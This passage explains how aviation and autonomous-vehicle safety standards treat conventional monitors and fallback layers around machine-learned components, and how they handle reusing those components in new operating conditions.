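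ASTM F3269 does not require developers of learned systems to adopt the method it describes. For those who adopt it, conventional software is the obvious way to build a trustworthy monitor and fallback.

Three other documents also stop short of demanding a non-learned layer in every system:

- ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective functions. It is a technical report, which informs and sets no requirements. It discusses conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls as one use among several, another being AI inside the safety function itself.
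- UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It leaves the architecture to the developer. A non-learned layer can make the argument easier, but the developer may argue in another way.
- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is guidance for applicants. It accepts that evidence about a learned component may fall short, and treats monitoring with a conventional backup as one way to reduce the remaining risk.

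This flexibility is sensible because the hazards differ so much. A rule that every layer must be non-learned would suit Auto GCAS but would rule out Waymo's validation layer, possibly leaving the car with a cruder check or none. However, an outsider who knows only that a product complies can't tell much about what kind of protection it has.

Bloomfield and Rushby place the choice on a spectrum, according to how much the safety argument relies on the learned component behaving well. They point out that engineers faced a similar choice with bought-in software of unknown history. Some put guards around the software so that the safety argument did not depend on how the supplier had written it.

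Standards address reuse more firmly than architecture. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has specific provisions for software reused from an earlier project, which call for an assessment when the aircraft or the application changes. Under UL 4600, the safety case should keep up with changes to the product and its surroundings. The European paper calls for applicants to define the operating conditions for which they designed a learned component. A company that moves a driving network from dry cities to snowy ones would have to compare the new conditions with that definition.

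A definition of the vehicle's operating conditions might list rain, darkness and types of road, yet omit whatever feature of the new city the network handles badly. Comparing the definition with the new city would still catch an obvious mismatch such as snow. The safety layer needs the same comparison, because its braking model, map and fallback may have suited only the old conditions.
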